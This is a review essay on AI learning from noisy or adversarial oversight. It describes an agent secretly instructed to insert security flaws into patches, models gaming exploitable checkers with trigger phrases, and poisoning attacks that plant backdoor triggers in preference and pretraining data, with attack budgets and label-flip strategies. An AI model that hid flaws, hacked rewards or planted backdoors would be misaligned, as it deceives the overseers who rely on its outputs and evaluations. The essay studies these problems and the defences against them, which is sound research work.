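Overman and Bayati tested this on 300 real software problems. An AI agent wrote three patches for each, and half the time it had secret instructions to put a security flaw in the most thorough one. Weaker models scored the patches without knowing what to look for. With a target of 5 per cent, the system accepted a flawed patch in 5.0 per cent of cases and solved 14.3 per cent of the problems. Always choosing the most thorough patch solved 29.0 per cent but accepted a flawed one in 55.0 per cent of cases.

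After each choice in the experiment, the system received a truthful report of whether the patch was flawed. The guarantee depends on these reports far more than on the overseers' scores. If a fixed number *C* of harmful acts go unreported, the bound on the share of harmful acts after *t* choices rises by *C*/*t*, which becomes negligible over a long run. But if half of all harmful acts go unreported, a target of 5 per cent permits a true rate of about 10 per cent, however long the agent runs.

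This way of learning also depends on harm occurring. Each harmless action makes the agent slightly less cautious, so it tends to move back towards risky actions until one causes harm. Overman and Bayati acknowledge that controlling a long-run rate is poorly suited to very rare catastrophes.

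## How do language models learn from noisy danger warnings and noisy rewards?

The learners described so far keep tallies or weights, and mathematicians can prove how many false signals they tolerate. There are no such proofs for language models, so most of the evidence about them comes from experiments. In some experiments the model reads its feedback and writes rules for itself, and in others the feedback changes the model's weights.

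### Writing rules from one-bit warnings

In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals*, Gallego (2026) had a language model work out safety rules from warnings that indicate only that a step was dangerous. The model played five small grid puzzles from the 2017 collection AI Safety Gridworlds. It saw a reward but not a second score that also took safety into account. The instructions explained how each puzzle worked but not what was dangerous.

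A run has three rounds of three episodes. In each episode, the model writes a complete plan of moves. A simulator carries out the plan, then reports the reward and which steps set off a warning. After each round, the model reviews the results and rewrites a list of at most ten rules. It carries only this list into the next round, and its weights never change.

With accurate warnings, the method worked well on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. In every puzzle, the median run set off no warnings in the final round. Without warnings, reviewing the results could make the model less safe. For example, in a boat race where it normally went the right way, its own reasoning led it to go the wrong way.

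Gallego then made harmless steps set off false warnings with a probability of 5, 10, 20 or 50 per cent. Dangerous steps still always set off a warning. The instructions mentioned that warnings might occasionally be noisy but didn't give the rate. The table shows the hidden scores for Claude Sonnet.

| Puzzle | Dangerous behaviour | Score if safe | Score if unsafe | Score with 50% spurious warnings |
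|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side effects | pushing a box into a corner for good | 43 | 35 | 35 |
| Off switch | disabling a device that may interrupt the agent | 42 | 38 | 42 |
| Absent supervisor | taking a forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching | 41 | 17 | 17 |
| Boat race | going round the track the wrong way | 20 | −10 | 20 |
| Whisky and gold | taking an item that makes later moves random | 44 | −4 | 44 |

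Gallego divides each score by its noise-free value and finds that scores fall by an average of 15 per cent at the highest noise rate. The score on the absent-supervisor puzzle falls most, to 0.41 of its noise-free value at a noise rate of 20 per cent.

I think the average understates the damage. In the side-effects puzzle, the model scored 35, the same as it would get by pushing the box straight into the corner. Gallego describes this result, which is 81 per cent of the safe score, as partially safe behaviour. In the other puzzle, the model scored 17, the same as it would get by always taking the forbidden shortcut. In both puzzles it did no better than it would have without warnings.

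Two of the three successes are also weak evidence of learning from warnings. Claude goes the right way round the boat track by default, and the random moves in the whisky puzzle reduced the visible reward so much that the model learned to avoid the item from reward alone. The off-switch puzzle was the only one where the model both needed the warnings and still learned from them at the highest noise rate.

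Chance may explain part of the fall. Without noise, runs with three random seeds scored between 35 and 43 in the side-effects puzzle, and between 17 and 41 with the absent supervisor. The median with the absent supervisor was 25, but the noise test uses 41 as its baseline. Both low scores in the table therefore also occurred with accurate warnings.

The strangest result came from the boat race, where the score fell from 20 to −10 when the rate of spurious warnings was 5 per cent but recovered at 10 per cent and above. Gallego suggests that a few spurious warnings mislead the model, while a large number lead it to discount them. A round of the boat race has 60 steps, so there would be about three spurious warnings per round at the 5 per cent rate and 30 at the 50 per cent rate.

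At higher noise rates, the model did write a rule to treat an action as dangerous only if it set off warnings in at least two episodes. If the agent takes a harmless step in three episodes, this rule wrongly labels the step dangerous less than 1 per cent of the time at the 5 per cent rate, but half the time at the 50 per cent rate. The rule therefore can't fully explain how the model coped with the heaviest noise. The collapse may have been an unlucky run. In another test, with accurate warnings but only one per episode, the model made the same mistake in the second round and recovered in the third.

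A 50 per cent false-alarm rate is also less severe here than it sounds, because dangerous steps always set off a warning. In most of the puzzles, one visit without a warning therefore proves that a step is harmless. Even at the highest rate, a harmless step has only a 1 in 512 chance of setting off a warning on all nine visits.

The absent-supervisor puzzle is an exception. Its warning marks a gap between the visible reward and the hidden score, which agree whenever the supervisor is present. The forbidden tile therefore triggers a genuine warning only in the half of episodes when the supervisor is away, so crossing it without a warning doesn't show that it is safe. This may be why noise seemed to do the most harm in this puzzle.

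Gallego did not test missed dangers or an adversary. If some dangers went unreported, silence would no longer prove a step safe in any of the puzzles, and Gallego expects these false permissions to be the more harmful kind of error. An adversary could do worse by staying silent about one dangerous step and warning about the safe detour every time. The model filters noise by looking for consistent patterns, and this pattern would be consistent. Because the model's rules are in plain language, a person reading them might still notice the mistake.

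### When pass-fail rewards still teach the right thing

When training changes a model's weights, nobody can read what the model has learned in the same way. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, the model answers a question several times, a checker passes or fails each answer, and training makes the passed answers more likely. The checker may be an answer key, a set of software tests or another language model. It acts as the overseer, so passing a wrong answer is a false permission and failing a correct one is a false alarm. Researchers mostly study these errors on mathematics and programming problems, where they can find out which signals were false, so the results apply to safety boundaries only by analogy.

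Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive a condition for this training to work when the checker makes random errors. Suppose the checker rewards a correct answer with probability *a* and a wrong one with probability *c*. Their index is

*J* = *a* − *c*

*J* is 1 for a perfect checker and 0 for one that guesses at random. If the checker errs with the same probability *p* on every answer, *J* is 1 − 2*p*, which reaches zero when *p* is one half, the error rate at which noisy bisection also fails.

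For example, suppose the model answers correctly 20 per cent of the time, and the checker rewards 90 per cent of correct answers and 40 per cent of wrong ones. *J* is then 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.5, and nearly two thirds of all rewards go to wrong answers. The model still improves, because the training method compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. A correct answer's expected reward is 0.4 above the average, and a wrong one's is 0.1 below it.

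In general, let *b* be the probability that the model answers wrongly. The average reward is *a* − *Jb*, so a correct answer earns *Jb* more than the average and a wrong one earns *J*(1 − *b*) less. The gap is always *J*. The method, known as GRPO, also divides these differences by the standard deviation of the rewards, σ, which makes the gap *J*/σ.

The size of an update depends on how often both kinds of answer occur, which gives a factor of *b*(1 − *b*). Turning the update into a change in *b* brings in the same factor again. With learning rate η, Rad and colleagues find that *b* changes at the rate

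−η × (*J*/σ) × *b*²(1 − *b*)²

Everything here except *J* is positive as long as the model gives some correct and some wrong answers. Wrong answers therefore become rarer when *J* is above zero and more common when it is below zero. When *J* is zero, training doesn't push their frequency either way. A model that never answers correctly can't improve, because there is no correct answer to reward.

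To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with three billion parameters, on about 10,000 Python programming problems. They flipped the results of the software tests at random and ran each setting five times. Before training, the model solved 12.8 per cent of a separate set of problems on its first attempt.

| *J* | Wrong answers passed | Correct answers failed | Problems solved after training |
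|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The fall in the last row is surprisingly large for a *J* so close to zero. Rad and colleagues note that a failing model may write answers that exceed the length limit and automatically get no reward. That would add false alarms and push *J* lower.

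The two rows with a *J* of 0.3 differ because of σ. At the model's starting accuracy, *J*/σ is about 2.3 times as large when all the errors are false alarms as when they are all false permissions. False alarms may not always do less damage, however. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a similar experiment that swapped the two error rates, with mixed results. With error rates of 5 and 50 per cent, the best reward was higher when false alarms were the more common error (0.896 against 0.878). With rates of 15 and 50 per cent, it was higher when false permissions were more common (0.886 against 0.860). These figures come from single runs, and the paper warns against drawing a general preference from them.

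Under Rad and colleagues' "rate, not fate" theory, noisy training should eventually reach the same accuracy as clean training as long as *J* is positive. They estimate that a *J* of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. All the noisy runs were still behind when their experiment stopped after 1,410 steps, so it doesn't show that noisy training catches up.

The paper's own equations also predict a growing delay when the checker rejects some correct answers. Late in training, cutting the remaining error to a hundredth of its value takes about 100 times as many steps with these false alarms, compared with about ten times as many without them. A long enough delay is hard to distinguish from a worse outcome.

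Many developers also add a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting point. Rad and colleagues show that training then settles where the penalty balances the reward, and that this point depends on *J*. With the penalty, even random noise changes the final accuracy.

### Errors a model can learn to trigger

The theory assumes the checker is equally likely to pass any wrong answer. Real checkers have particular weaknesses, and a model in training may find them. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of checker errors and concluded that the kind of error matters more than the rate.

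Their review supports the theory for random errors, with exceptions. In one study it covers, a model trained with the rewards reversed on 40 per cent of questions scored 72 per cent on a mathematics test, compared with 76 per cent without noise. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, collapsed with only 30 per cent reversed, although *J* was still 0.4.

An *exploitable* error is a false permission that the model can learn to trigger. One language-model judge in the review tended to approve answers that opened with a stock phrase. By the end of training against this judge, 94 per cent of the model's outputs were the phrase "Thought Process:".

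Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied such errors in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* by adding them to an otherwise perfect checker. They trained two models to add and subtract decimal numbers. The table shows the percentage of new problems each model solved on its first attempt.

| Checker's errors | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6 | 16.2 |
| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
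| Passes half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Fails half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Passes wrong answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Passes anything containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

*J* can't explain the last row. This checker never marked a correct answer wrong, so *a* was always 1 and *J* could not fall below zero. In theory, learning should at worst have stopped, but the models lost nearly all their initial ability.

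They did so because the checker rewarded one style of answer every time and other styles only when the answer was correct, which at first was about a fifth of the time. Training therefore favoured the rewarded style even when its answers were wrong. When that style was opening with "Certainly", which doesn't interfere with arithmetic, the models kept what they had learned but had little reason to improve further. When it was using the word "python", they wrote computer code they couldn't run and made up its output.

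The value of *J* at the start of training can be badly misleading. In one run, the checker passed any answer containing the words "reason step by", which appeared in about 13 per cent of answers before training. *J* was above 0.8 at that point, yet the model ended up repeating its instructions and solved about 2 per cent of the problems.

In another test, the checker marked every correct answer written in English as wrong. *J* was barely above zero at first, but training succeeded after a delay. The Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese, and the OLMo model inserted repeated words that confused the language detector.

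A checker that makes fewer errors can even lead to worse learning. Egashira and colleagues took the checker that passed near misses and changed it to pass them on only one side of the right answer. It then passed fewer wrong answers, but the models learned less, probably because the rewards pushed them towards consistently high or consistently low estimates.

So the claim that noise changes only the speed of learning is false when the errors are systematic. No adversary like the liar in the guessing game has to place these errors where they do the most harm, because training pushes the model toward whatever earns a reward, including dangerous actions that are wrongly permitted.

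Egashira and colleagues found that the collapse depended on how reliably the trick worked. When "python" earned a false pass only 80 per cent of the time, training was much slower but no longer collapsed completely, and at 50 per cent the models ignored the trick. Using a perfect checker on every tenth step rescued runs that would otherwise have stalled. The collapsing runs needed it on every second step, and even then the models usually kept using "python" alongside correct reasoning.

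### Wrong answer keys and weak judges

Gupta and Joshi also describe systematic errors that a model can't exploit, and they count wrong answer keys among them. Their figures come from *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), in which Zhu and Kang trained a model on mathematics problems with some or all of the answers replaced by wrong ones. With 10 per cent of the answers wrong, average accuracy was 1.5 points lower than with a clean key. With all of them wrong, it was 9.8 points lower, about the same as when the model was rewarded only for putting its answer in the required format.

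Earlier researchers had reported much smaller losses. Zhu and Kang found that 16.4 per cent of the supposedly wrong answers in the earlier data were correct or equivalent to a correct answer, and removed them.

I doubt that "can't exploit" is the right description here. The wrong answers were ones the model had produced before training. Zhu and Kang report that it earned on average 149 per cent more reward from the all-wrong key than from the clean one, because it only had to repeat mistakes it already tended to make. The model was therefore rewarded for wrong answers even without a trigger phrase.

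A wrong answer key resembles an overseer with a fixed misunderstanding. On the affected question, every correct answer fails and one wrong answer always passes, so *J* is negative for that question even if its average over all questions is high. A training method designed to correct for random errors did not consistently improve results, even when Zhu and Kang gave it the true error rate.

Ordinary human mistakes have a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a widely used collection of database queries and corrected 372 of them. Training five models on the corrected versions raised their accuracy by 5.7 to 12.1 points.

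Gupta and Joshi report that language models acting as judges left the trained model worse than it started when their accuracy was 81 per cent or less, and improved it when their accuracy was 92 per cent or more. Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), who ran the experiment in *VerifyBench*, write more cautiously that weak judges may degrade the model. They trained one small model with four judges and one rule-based checker. The judges scored about 61, 81, 92 and 95 per cent on a test of 2,000 answers, so the results don't show where between 81 and 92 per cent the effect changes direction.

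Half of the answers in that test were correct, so *J* equals twice the accuracy minus one, or about 0.62 for the judge with 81 per cent accuracy. If that judge's errors had been random, they would have slowed learning without reversing it. The model may have learned to trigger the judge's errors, or the judge may have been less accurate on this model's answers than on the test.

A judge's accuracy can change as the model it judges improves. Gupta and Joshi cite a judge working without an answer key that caught 68 per cent of wrong answers from weaker models but only 17 per cent from stronger ones. A developer who measures a judge's accuracy only before training may have little idea how often it is wrong by the end.

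Of the 46 studies in the review that trained a model, 44 used one from the Qwen family, and some of these models improve for reasons unrelated to the quality of the reward. Random rewards raised one Qwen model's score on a standard mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Researchers disagree about why, but one explanation is that the model had already seen many of the test questions. A high score after noisy training is therefore poor evidence that the model learned from the true signals.

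## How many poisoned preference labels does it take to change a language model?

Published figures range from 250 records to several per cent of a dataset. Both can be right because they describe different attacks. Changing a model's general behaviour takes far more false labels than making it misbehave after a secret phrase that appears in no unpoisoned record.

### How a label becomes behaviour

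Developers often teach a language model what is acceptable by having people compare two answers to the same prompt. Each record holds the prompt, the two answers and a label for the better one. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a separate *reward model* first learns to give answers scores that fit the labels. If two answers score *r*₁ and *r*₂, the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that a person prefers the first with probability

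1 / (1 + e^(*r*₂ − *r*₁))

The developer then trains the language model to write answers that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point.

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) skips the reward model. For any given scores, the language model that best balances score against penalty follows a known formula, which multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Solving this formula for the score expresses it in terms of how much more likely training has made the answer. DPO substitutes this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula and fits the language model directly to the labels.

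An attacker can corrupt these records in two ways. A *label flip* reverses which answer a record marks as better, without changing the text. A flip that marks a harmful answer as better than a refusal is a false permission. An *injection attack* adds new records, so the attacker may also choose the prompts and answers.

Flipping a preference label removes the true label's pull on the model and adds a pull in the opposite direction. Suppose the model already gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 of being preferred. The true label would pull it further toward that answer with a strength of only 0.2, because there is little left to learn, while the false label pulls it away with a strength of 0.8. The flip therefore changes the pull by 1, and it would do the same if the model were undecided, at 0.5. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) proves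 that under DPO each flip shifts the pull by the same amount at every stage of training. The proof covers *log-linear* models, which rate answers by a weighted sum of fixed features.

### The first experiments

Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, studied an annotator who adds a secret word to harmful prompts and marks the more harmful answer as better. They simulated this by altering part of a public dataset of about 42,500 comparisons. With 0.5 per cent of the records altered, or about 210, the reward model's accuracy on prompts with the secret word fell from 75 to 44 per cent, so it preferred the harmful answer more often than not. On ordinary prompts it stayed about as accurate as before, even with 10 per cent altered, so a routine accuracy test would have missed the attack.

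The language model was harder to corrupt than the reward model. The attacker had to poison about 5 per cent of the records, roughly 2,100, for the secret word to work after the full training. In the final stage, the language model writes new answers and the reward model scores them, so the attacker controls neither the answers nor the labels. Fewer poisoned records were enough when training made more passes over the data or when the attack covered a single topic, such as murder.

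*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine, 2025) describes two other early attacks with different aims. RankPoison flipped labels so that the trained model wrote noticeably longer answers, but otherwise had little effect on the model's alignment. Tests of many models with PoisonBench showed a log-linear relation between the share of poisoned preference data and the effect, so even small shares mattered. *Best-of-Venom* (2024) injected new preference pairs, which made up 5.1 per cent of the data in one setup. Two further reports from 2024 put the share needed for a harmful effect at 0.3 and 0.5 per cent.

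Such low figures depend on which labels the attacker flips. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on about 102,000 comparisons related to safety. They flipped labels either at random or on the pairs that most strongly favoured safe behaviour. They identified those pairs from the internal activity of a reward model trained on the original labels. The table shows how a one-billion-parameter model then scored on standard tests of safety and ordinary conversation.

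| Labels flipped | Safety, chosen flips | Safety, random flips | Conversation, chosen flips | Conversation, random flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.3 | 92.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |
| 0.5% | 83.1 | 93.2 | 89.1 | 91.9 |
| 1% | 79.7 | 91.9 | 89.1 | 89.9 |
| 2.5% | 78.1 | 92.0 | 87.7 | 88.3 |
| 5% | 71.8 | 92.8 | 91.3 | 84.1 |

Flipping about 500 chosen labels damaged the safety score more than flipping 5,000 random ones, and the conversation score did not reveal the damage. Shi and colleagues did not train a language model with these reward models, and Rando and Tramèr's results suggest that part of the damage might not have carried over to one.

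### Outweighing the honest records

Theory can separate what an attacker needs from what one particular attack happened to use. Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, consider an attacker who adds records to push the learner to a complete target policy. The attacker knows everything about the learner and can invent a pair of answers with any features. For RLHF with a linear reward model and one answer per prompt, the attacker never needs more than about

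3.6 × (λ*w*² + 2*nw*)

added records, where *n* is the number of honest records, λ is the strength of a penalty on large weights, and *w* is the length of the list of weights that makes the target policy optimal. This number grows in proportion to the dataset. With *w* = 1, it comes to more than seven added records for every honest one.

Nika and colleagues prove that adding records in proportion to the size of the dataset is enough for the attacker. They don't prove that the attacker needs that many, although Yang and colleagues describe the result that way. Nika and colleagues' lower bound for DPO shrinks as the honest dataset grows and eventually falls below zero, where it no longer rules out any number of records. Where DPO and RLHF can be compared, they find that DPO tends to stay closer to its starting point, and that the difference grows as the target gets farther away.

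For label flips, Yang and colleagues do prove a minimum that can grow with the dataset. Training settles where all the pulls balance. To make it settle at the target policy, the flips must cancel the total pull that the honest records would exert there. If that total has length *G* and β is DPO's setting for the strength of its penalty, each flip can cancel at most 2β, so the attacker needs at least

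*G* / (2β)

flips. Suppose the honest records pull against the target with an average strength of 0.1β. The attacker must then flip at least 5 per cent of them, whether there are a thousand or a million. For a target that honest records contradict, the fraction is therefore the right measure.

The flips must also pull in useful directions. If no flip shifts the total by more than *B*, and no two shifts have a cosine similarity above μ, then *K* flips together shift it by at most

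*B* × √(*K* + μ*K*(*K* − 1))

With μ = 0.2, ten flips achieve at most 5.3 times *B*, rather than ten times. If the honest pull is stronger than that limit, a developer can be certain that no choice of ten flips reaches the target exactly. However, μ is the highest similarity between any two records, so a single pair of near-duplicates can bring it close to 1. The certificate is then hardly better than assuming that all flips pull the same way.

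Finding the smallest set of label flips is a hard computational problem in general. Yang and colleagues tested two search methods on small samples from a public preference dataset, with 7 flips among 50 records and 10 among 401. They chose the records to flip at random, computed the policy those flips would produce, and checked whether the methods could recover the set from that target policy, so these numbers don't measure how few flips an attacker needs. With 50 records, both methods found all seven flips, and the resulting policy was about 19 times closer to the target than to the policy from honest labels.

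An attacker who has already chosen which preference labels to flip may be able to get the same effect with fewer flips. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (Kusaka, Saito and colleagues, 2025) notes that when a dataset has many more records than the reward model has features, different sets of flips can lead to the same reward model, so the attacker can pick the smallest set. A reward model with more features leaves fewer alternatives, so the attacker may need to flip more labels.

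Kusaka and colleagues started from the RankPoison attack, with 5 per cent of labels flipped to make answers longer, and trained three models with DPO. Their method reduced the number of flips by 8 to 13 per cent on a dataset of 73,907 pairs and by 20 to 30 per cent on one of 160,800 pairs, where about 5,600 to 6,400 flips remained. It did not reduce the number on a third dataset, which had fewer training records than the models had features.

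On the largest dataset, using fewer flips weakened the effect. In the smallest model, Phi-3.5-mini, the original flips made answers 55 per cent longer, while the reduced set made them only 27 per cent longer. In the other two models, the effect shrank by about a fifth. The theory predicts the same effect from fewer flips if the attacker can adjust the probability of each label continuously and the reward model's features stay fixed, but neither condition held in this experiment.

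### When the count matters more than the fraction

Backdoors planted in ordinary training text seem to follow a different rule, in which the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the text. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 such documents, but failed with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of its training text.

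When they fine-tuned a finished model to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples again made little difference to how many poisoned examples the attack needed.

Simple arithmetic helps reconcile this with the results on fractions. Suppose a model learns one preference from *m* labels, of which *k* are false, and no other records affect that preference. The best fit to the Bradley–Terry formula gives the right answer a probability of 1 − *k*/*m*. If 250 of 50,000 labels about refusing harmful requests are false, the model still favours refusal with a probability of 0.995. But if an invented word appears only in those 250 records, every label that shows what to do after that word is false, and adding a million honest records without the word would not change that.

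The relevant fraction is therefore the share of false labels among records that bear on the same behaviour. In the fine-tuning experiment, Souly and colleagues paired each poisoned example with one honest refusal of a harmful request that lacked the trigger. They increased only the number of harmless examples, which had nothing to do with the trigger, so it is unsurprising that these diluted the attack so little.

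The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the behaviour being planted. *SilentCall* (2026) reports 161 fine-tuning runs intended to plant hidden tool calls in a four-billion-parameter model. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even when they made up nearly half the data, and success became common only from about 1,000. When poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones, the model tended to misbehave even without the trigger, which would expose the attack.

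The following table sets some of these budgets side by side. The counts for preference data are approximate.

| Work | What the attacker corrupts | Count | Share of the data | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rando and Tramèr | comparisons with a secret word | 210 | 0.5% | reward model usually prefers harm after the word |
| Rando and Tramèr | comparisons with a secret word | 2,100 | 5% | language model obeys the word after full training |
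| Shi and colleagues | chosen safety labels | 500 | 0.5% | reward model's safety score falls by 9 points |
| Kusaka and colleagues | chosen labels, no trigger | 5,600 to 6,400 | 3.5% to 4% | language model writes longer answers |
| Souly and colleagues | pretraining documents | 250 | 0.00016% to 0.0035% | gibberish after the trigger |

The last attack looks negligible and the others look easy when measured in percentages, but counts give nearly the opposite impression. Anyone who can publish web pages might manage 250 documents, but an annotator who made one comparison a minute would need more than 90 hours to falsify 5,600 labels, and couldn't choose which records to receive. Neither number is much of an obstacle for someone who can edit the finished file.

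A backdoor planted early must also survive later training, which Souly and colleagues did not test. Later results conflict on whether backdoors do. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), poisoning 2 per cent of the fine-tuning data made a trigger work more than 90 per cent of the time, but DPO on clean preferences then deactivated it. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tracked backdoors from pretraining through fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, the trigger worked at least once in 32 attempts on 24 per cent of prompts after DPO and on 20 per cent at the end of training. With 0.01 per cent or less poisoned, it worked on at most 1.4 per cent of prompts at the end of training. The results at these lower poisoning rates come from single runs, but they suggest that 250 documents would not be enough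 for every kind of backdoor.

### What robust training recovers

A defender can also use the fixed effect of a flip. Its size depends only on how much the features of the two answers differ, so a developer can calculate it without knowing whether the label is true. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) uses this in a method called Trim-K. Before training, Trim-K deletes the *K* records whose labels could do the most damage if flipped, whether or not those labels are false. A softer version keeps these records but gives them less weight.

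The guarantee assumes a log-linear model, training that stays within a fixed distance of its starting point, and a *K* at least as large as the true number of flips. It doesn't require any labels known to be correct. Whichever labels the attacker flips, the average pull per record differs from that of ordinary DPO on clean data by at most

*b* + *K*δ / (*N* − *K*)

Here *N* is the number of records and δ is the largest shift that flipping any of the remaining records could cause. The first term, *b*, is the error from deleting records whose labels may have been true. If we divide the whole expression by a measure of the training objective's curvature, we get a limit on how far the trained model's parameters can end up from the clean ones, however long training lasts.

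Suppose there are 1,000 records and *K* = 50, and that flipping any of the 50 most dangerous records would shift the total pull by 1.5, while flipping any other would shift it by at most 0.5. Without a defence, the attacker can move the average pull by at most 50 × 1.5 / 1,000 = 0.075. After the 50 most dangerous records are trimmed, the surviving flips can move it by at most 50 × 0.5 / 950, or about 0.026. But the general formula for *b* allows an error of up to 0.1 from the deletions alone. That value is never smaller than the most an attacker could do without the defence, so the guarantee is better than having no defence only if the deleted records would have taught the model much the same as the rest.

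In the main tests, the researchers flipped 30 per cent of 160,000 training labels, a level they call a severe stress test. They measured the damage by the KL divergence between the resulting model and one trained on clean labels. KL divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When the attacker flipped the records with the largest possible effects, the divergence was 0.155 for ordinary DPO, 0.064 for the softer defence and 0.018 for Trim-K. This attack is the ideal case for Trim-K, because Trim-K deletes exactly the records the attacker flipped. The remaining 0.018 comes from training without those records.

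The gain was much smaller against a targeted attack from the researchers' earlier paper. DPO with an added penalty for moving away from the starting point had a divergence of 0.130, and adding Trim-K reduced it by 9 per cent, to 0.118.

The defence can also do more harm than good when few labels are false, because it loses good data. On three datasets, the versions with the added penalty did better than ordinary DPO when 20 to 30 per cent of labels were false, but the attacks in the table above used 5 per cent or less. As in the searches with a known number of lies, the guarantee no longer holds if the budget is set too low, and a budget set too high is wasteful. The tests mostly used simple models on top of fixed text features, with some preliminary experiments on small nonlinear models, so they don't show how well Trim-K would protect a full language model.

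Shi and colleagues instead cleaned their data by content, removing the pairs that seemed to contribute least to safety or to work against it. Removing 4 per cent raised the safety score from 92.3 to 94.2 in the smaller reward model and from 94.9 to 96.5 in a larger one, while random removal made little difference. They tested the method on the dataset's existing errors, and an attacker who knew the method could look for label flips it would miss.

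### How far a preference dataset resembles a search game

A finished preference dataset is a batch of questions, so an adversary can use the batch liar's strategy of falsifying half of the answers on which two candidate rules differ. Suppose "refuse all requests for malware" and "refuse unless the user claims to be a researcher" give different labels on only 400 of 160,800 records. If an adversary flips 200 of those labels, or 0.12 per cent of the dataset, no training method that relies only on the labels can determine which rule is correct.

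A questioner can choose a batch of questions so that any two candidate rules give different answers to many of them, but nobody designs preference datasets this way. The prompts are whatever annotators or users wrote, so some distinctions between rules have thousands of labels and others have two or three. A low overall rate of false labels therefore guarantees little about any particular rule.

Comparisons are also rarely labelled more than once. In the dataset Rando and Tramèr used, one person chose each prompt and ranked the two answers. If each comparison had to be settled separately, as with threshold questions in a batch, protecting 160,800 comparisons against 804 lies (0.5 per cent) would take 1,609 labels per comparison. Training needs far fewer because a model generalises from one comparison to others like it, but generalisation also spreads the effect of a false label to comparisons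 the attacker never altered.

Extra preference records don't automatically expose false labels the way extra questions expose lies in the search games. DPO doesn't keep a tally for each candidate rule; it fits a compromise across all the labels. In Kusaka and colleagues' experiments, surplus records gave the attacker more sets of labels to choose from when deciding which to flip.

Errors chosen by an adversary do more damage than random ones here too. When Shi and colleagues flipped labels at random, the safety score barely changed, much as random reward errors often only slow training. Flipping a tenth as many chosen labels lowered the score sharply. A developer who estimates the error rate by rechecking a random sample of labels would probably find the 0.5 per cent unremarkable, since people disagree about far more comparisons than that.

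Hidden triggers fall outside the search game. The rules "always refuse" and "refuse unless the secret word appears" agree on every honest record, so honest labels cannot distinguish them. A clean model refuses when the word appears only because it generalises from prompts without it, and the attacker needs just enough records to overcome that tendency. Every label on prompts with the word is false, which is a higher fraction of lies than any limit in the search theory allows.

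A tester would have to ask about the trigger to find it. It is unclear whether asking about something similar would help. Abbas and colleagues report that variations of the trigger that never appeared in training often activated the backdoors in PoisonBench. But in Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning experiments, the models usually still refused when a phrase was only similar to the trigger.

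## Does asking several overseers help?

If one overseer may be wrong, an agent can ask several and follow the majority. This works well when overseers err independently. Suppose each of five overseers answers wrongly 20 per cent of the time. The majority is wrong only if at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ ≈ 0.058

or about 6 per cent. The factors 10 and 5 count the ways to choose which three or four overseers err. A bound in *Minority Reports* (2025) implies that on large panels each extra pair of overseers multiplies the error by about 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.64 when *p* is 0.2. It takes 13 such overseers to bring the majority's error below 1 per cent.

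### A blind spot in common

Now suppose the overseers share a blind spot that makes them all wrong in one case out of ten, perhaps because they learned the rules from the same faulty guideline. In the other cases, each errs independently one time in nine. Each overseer is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, so measuring individual accuracy would not reveal the shared blind spot.

| Overseers | Majority wrong, independent errors | Majority wrong, shared blind spot |
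|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.0% | 20.0% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 13.1% |
| 5 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 10.1% |
| 13 | 0.7% | 10.0% |

No panel of these overseers, however large, has an error rate below 10 per cent. Unanimous agreement is also much weaker evidence that the overseers are right. When five independent overseers all agree, the chance that they are wrong is 0.1 per cent, but when the five share the blind spot, it is about 17 per cent.

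Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, prove that a system that treats shared bias as independent evidence can become arbitrarily confident in a wrong label. When reviewers approve a label, their own system allows that the label may be right or that the reviewers may share a bias towards it. If more reviews of the same kind can't distinguish these explanations, the system evaluates whether to acquire a different kind of evidence.

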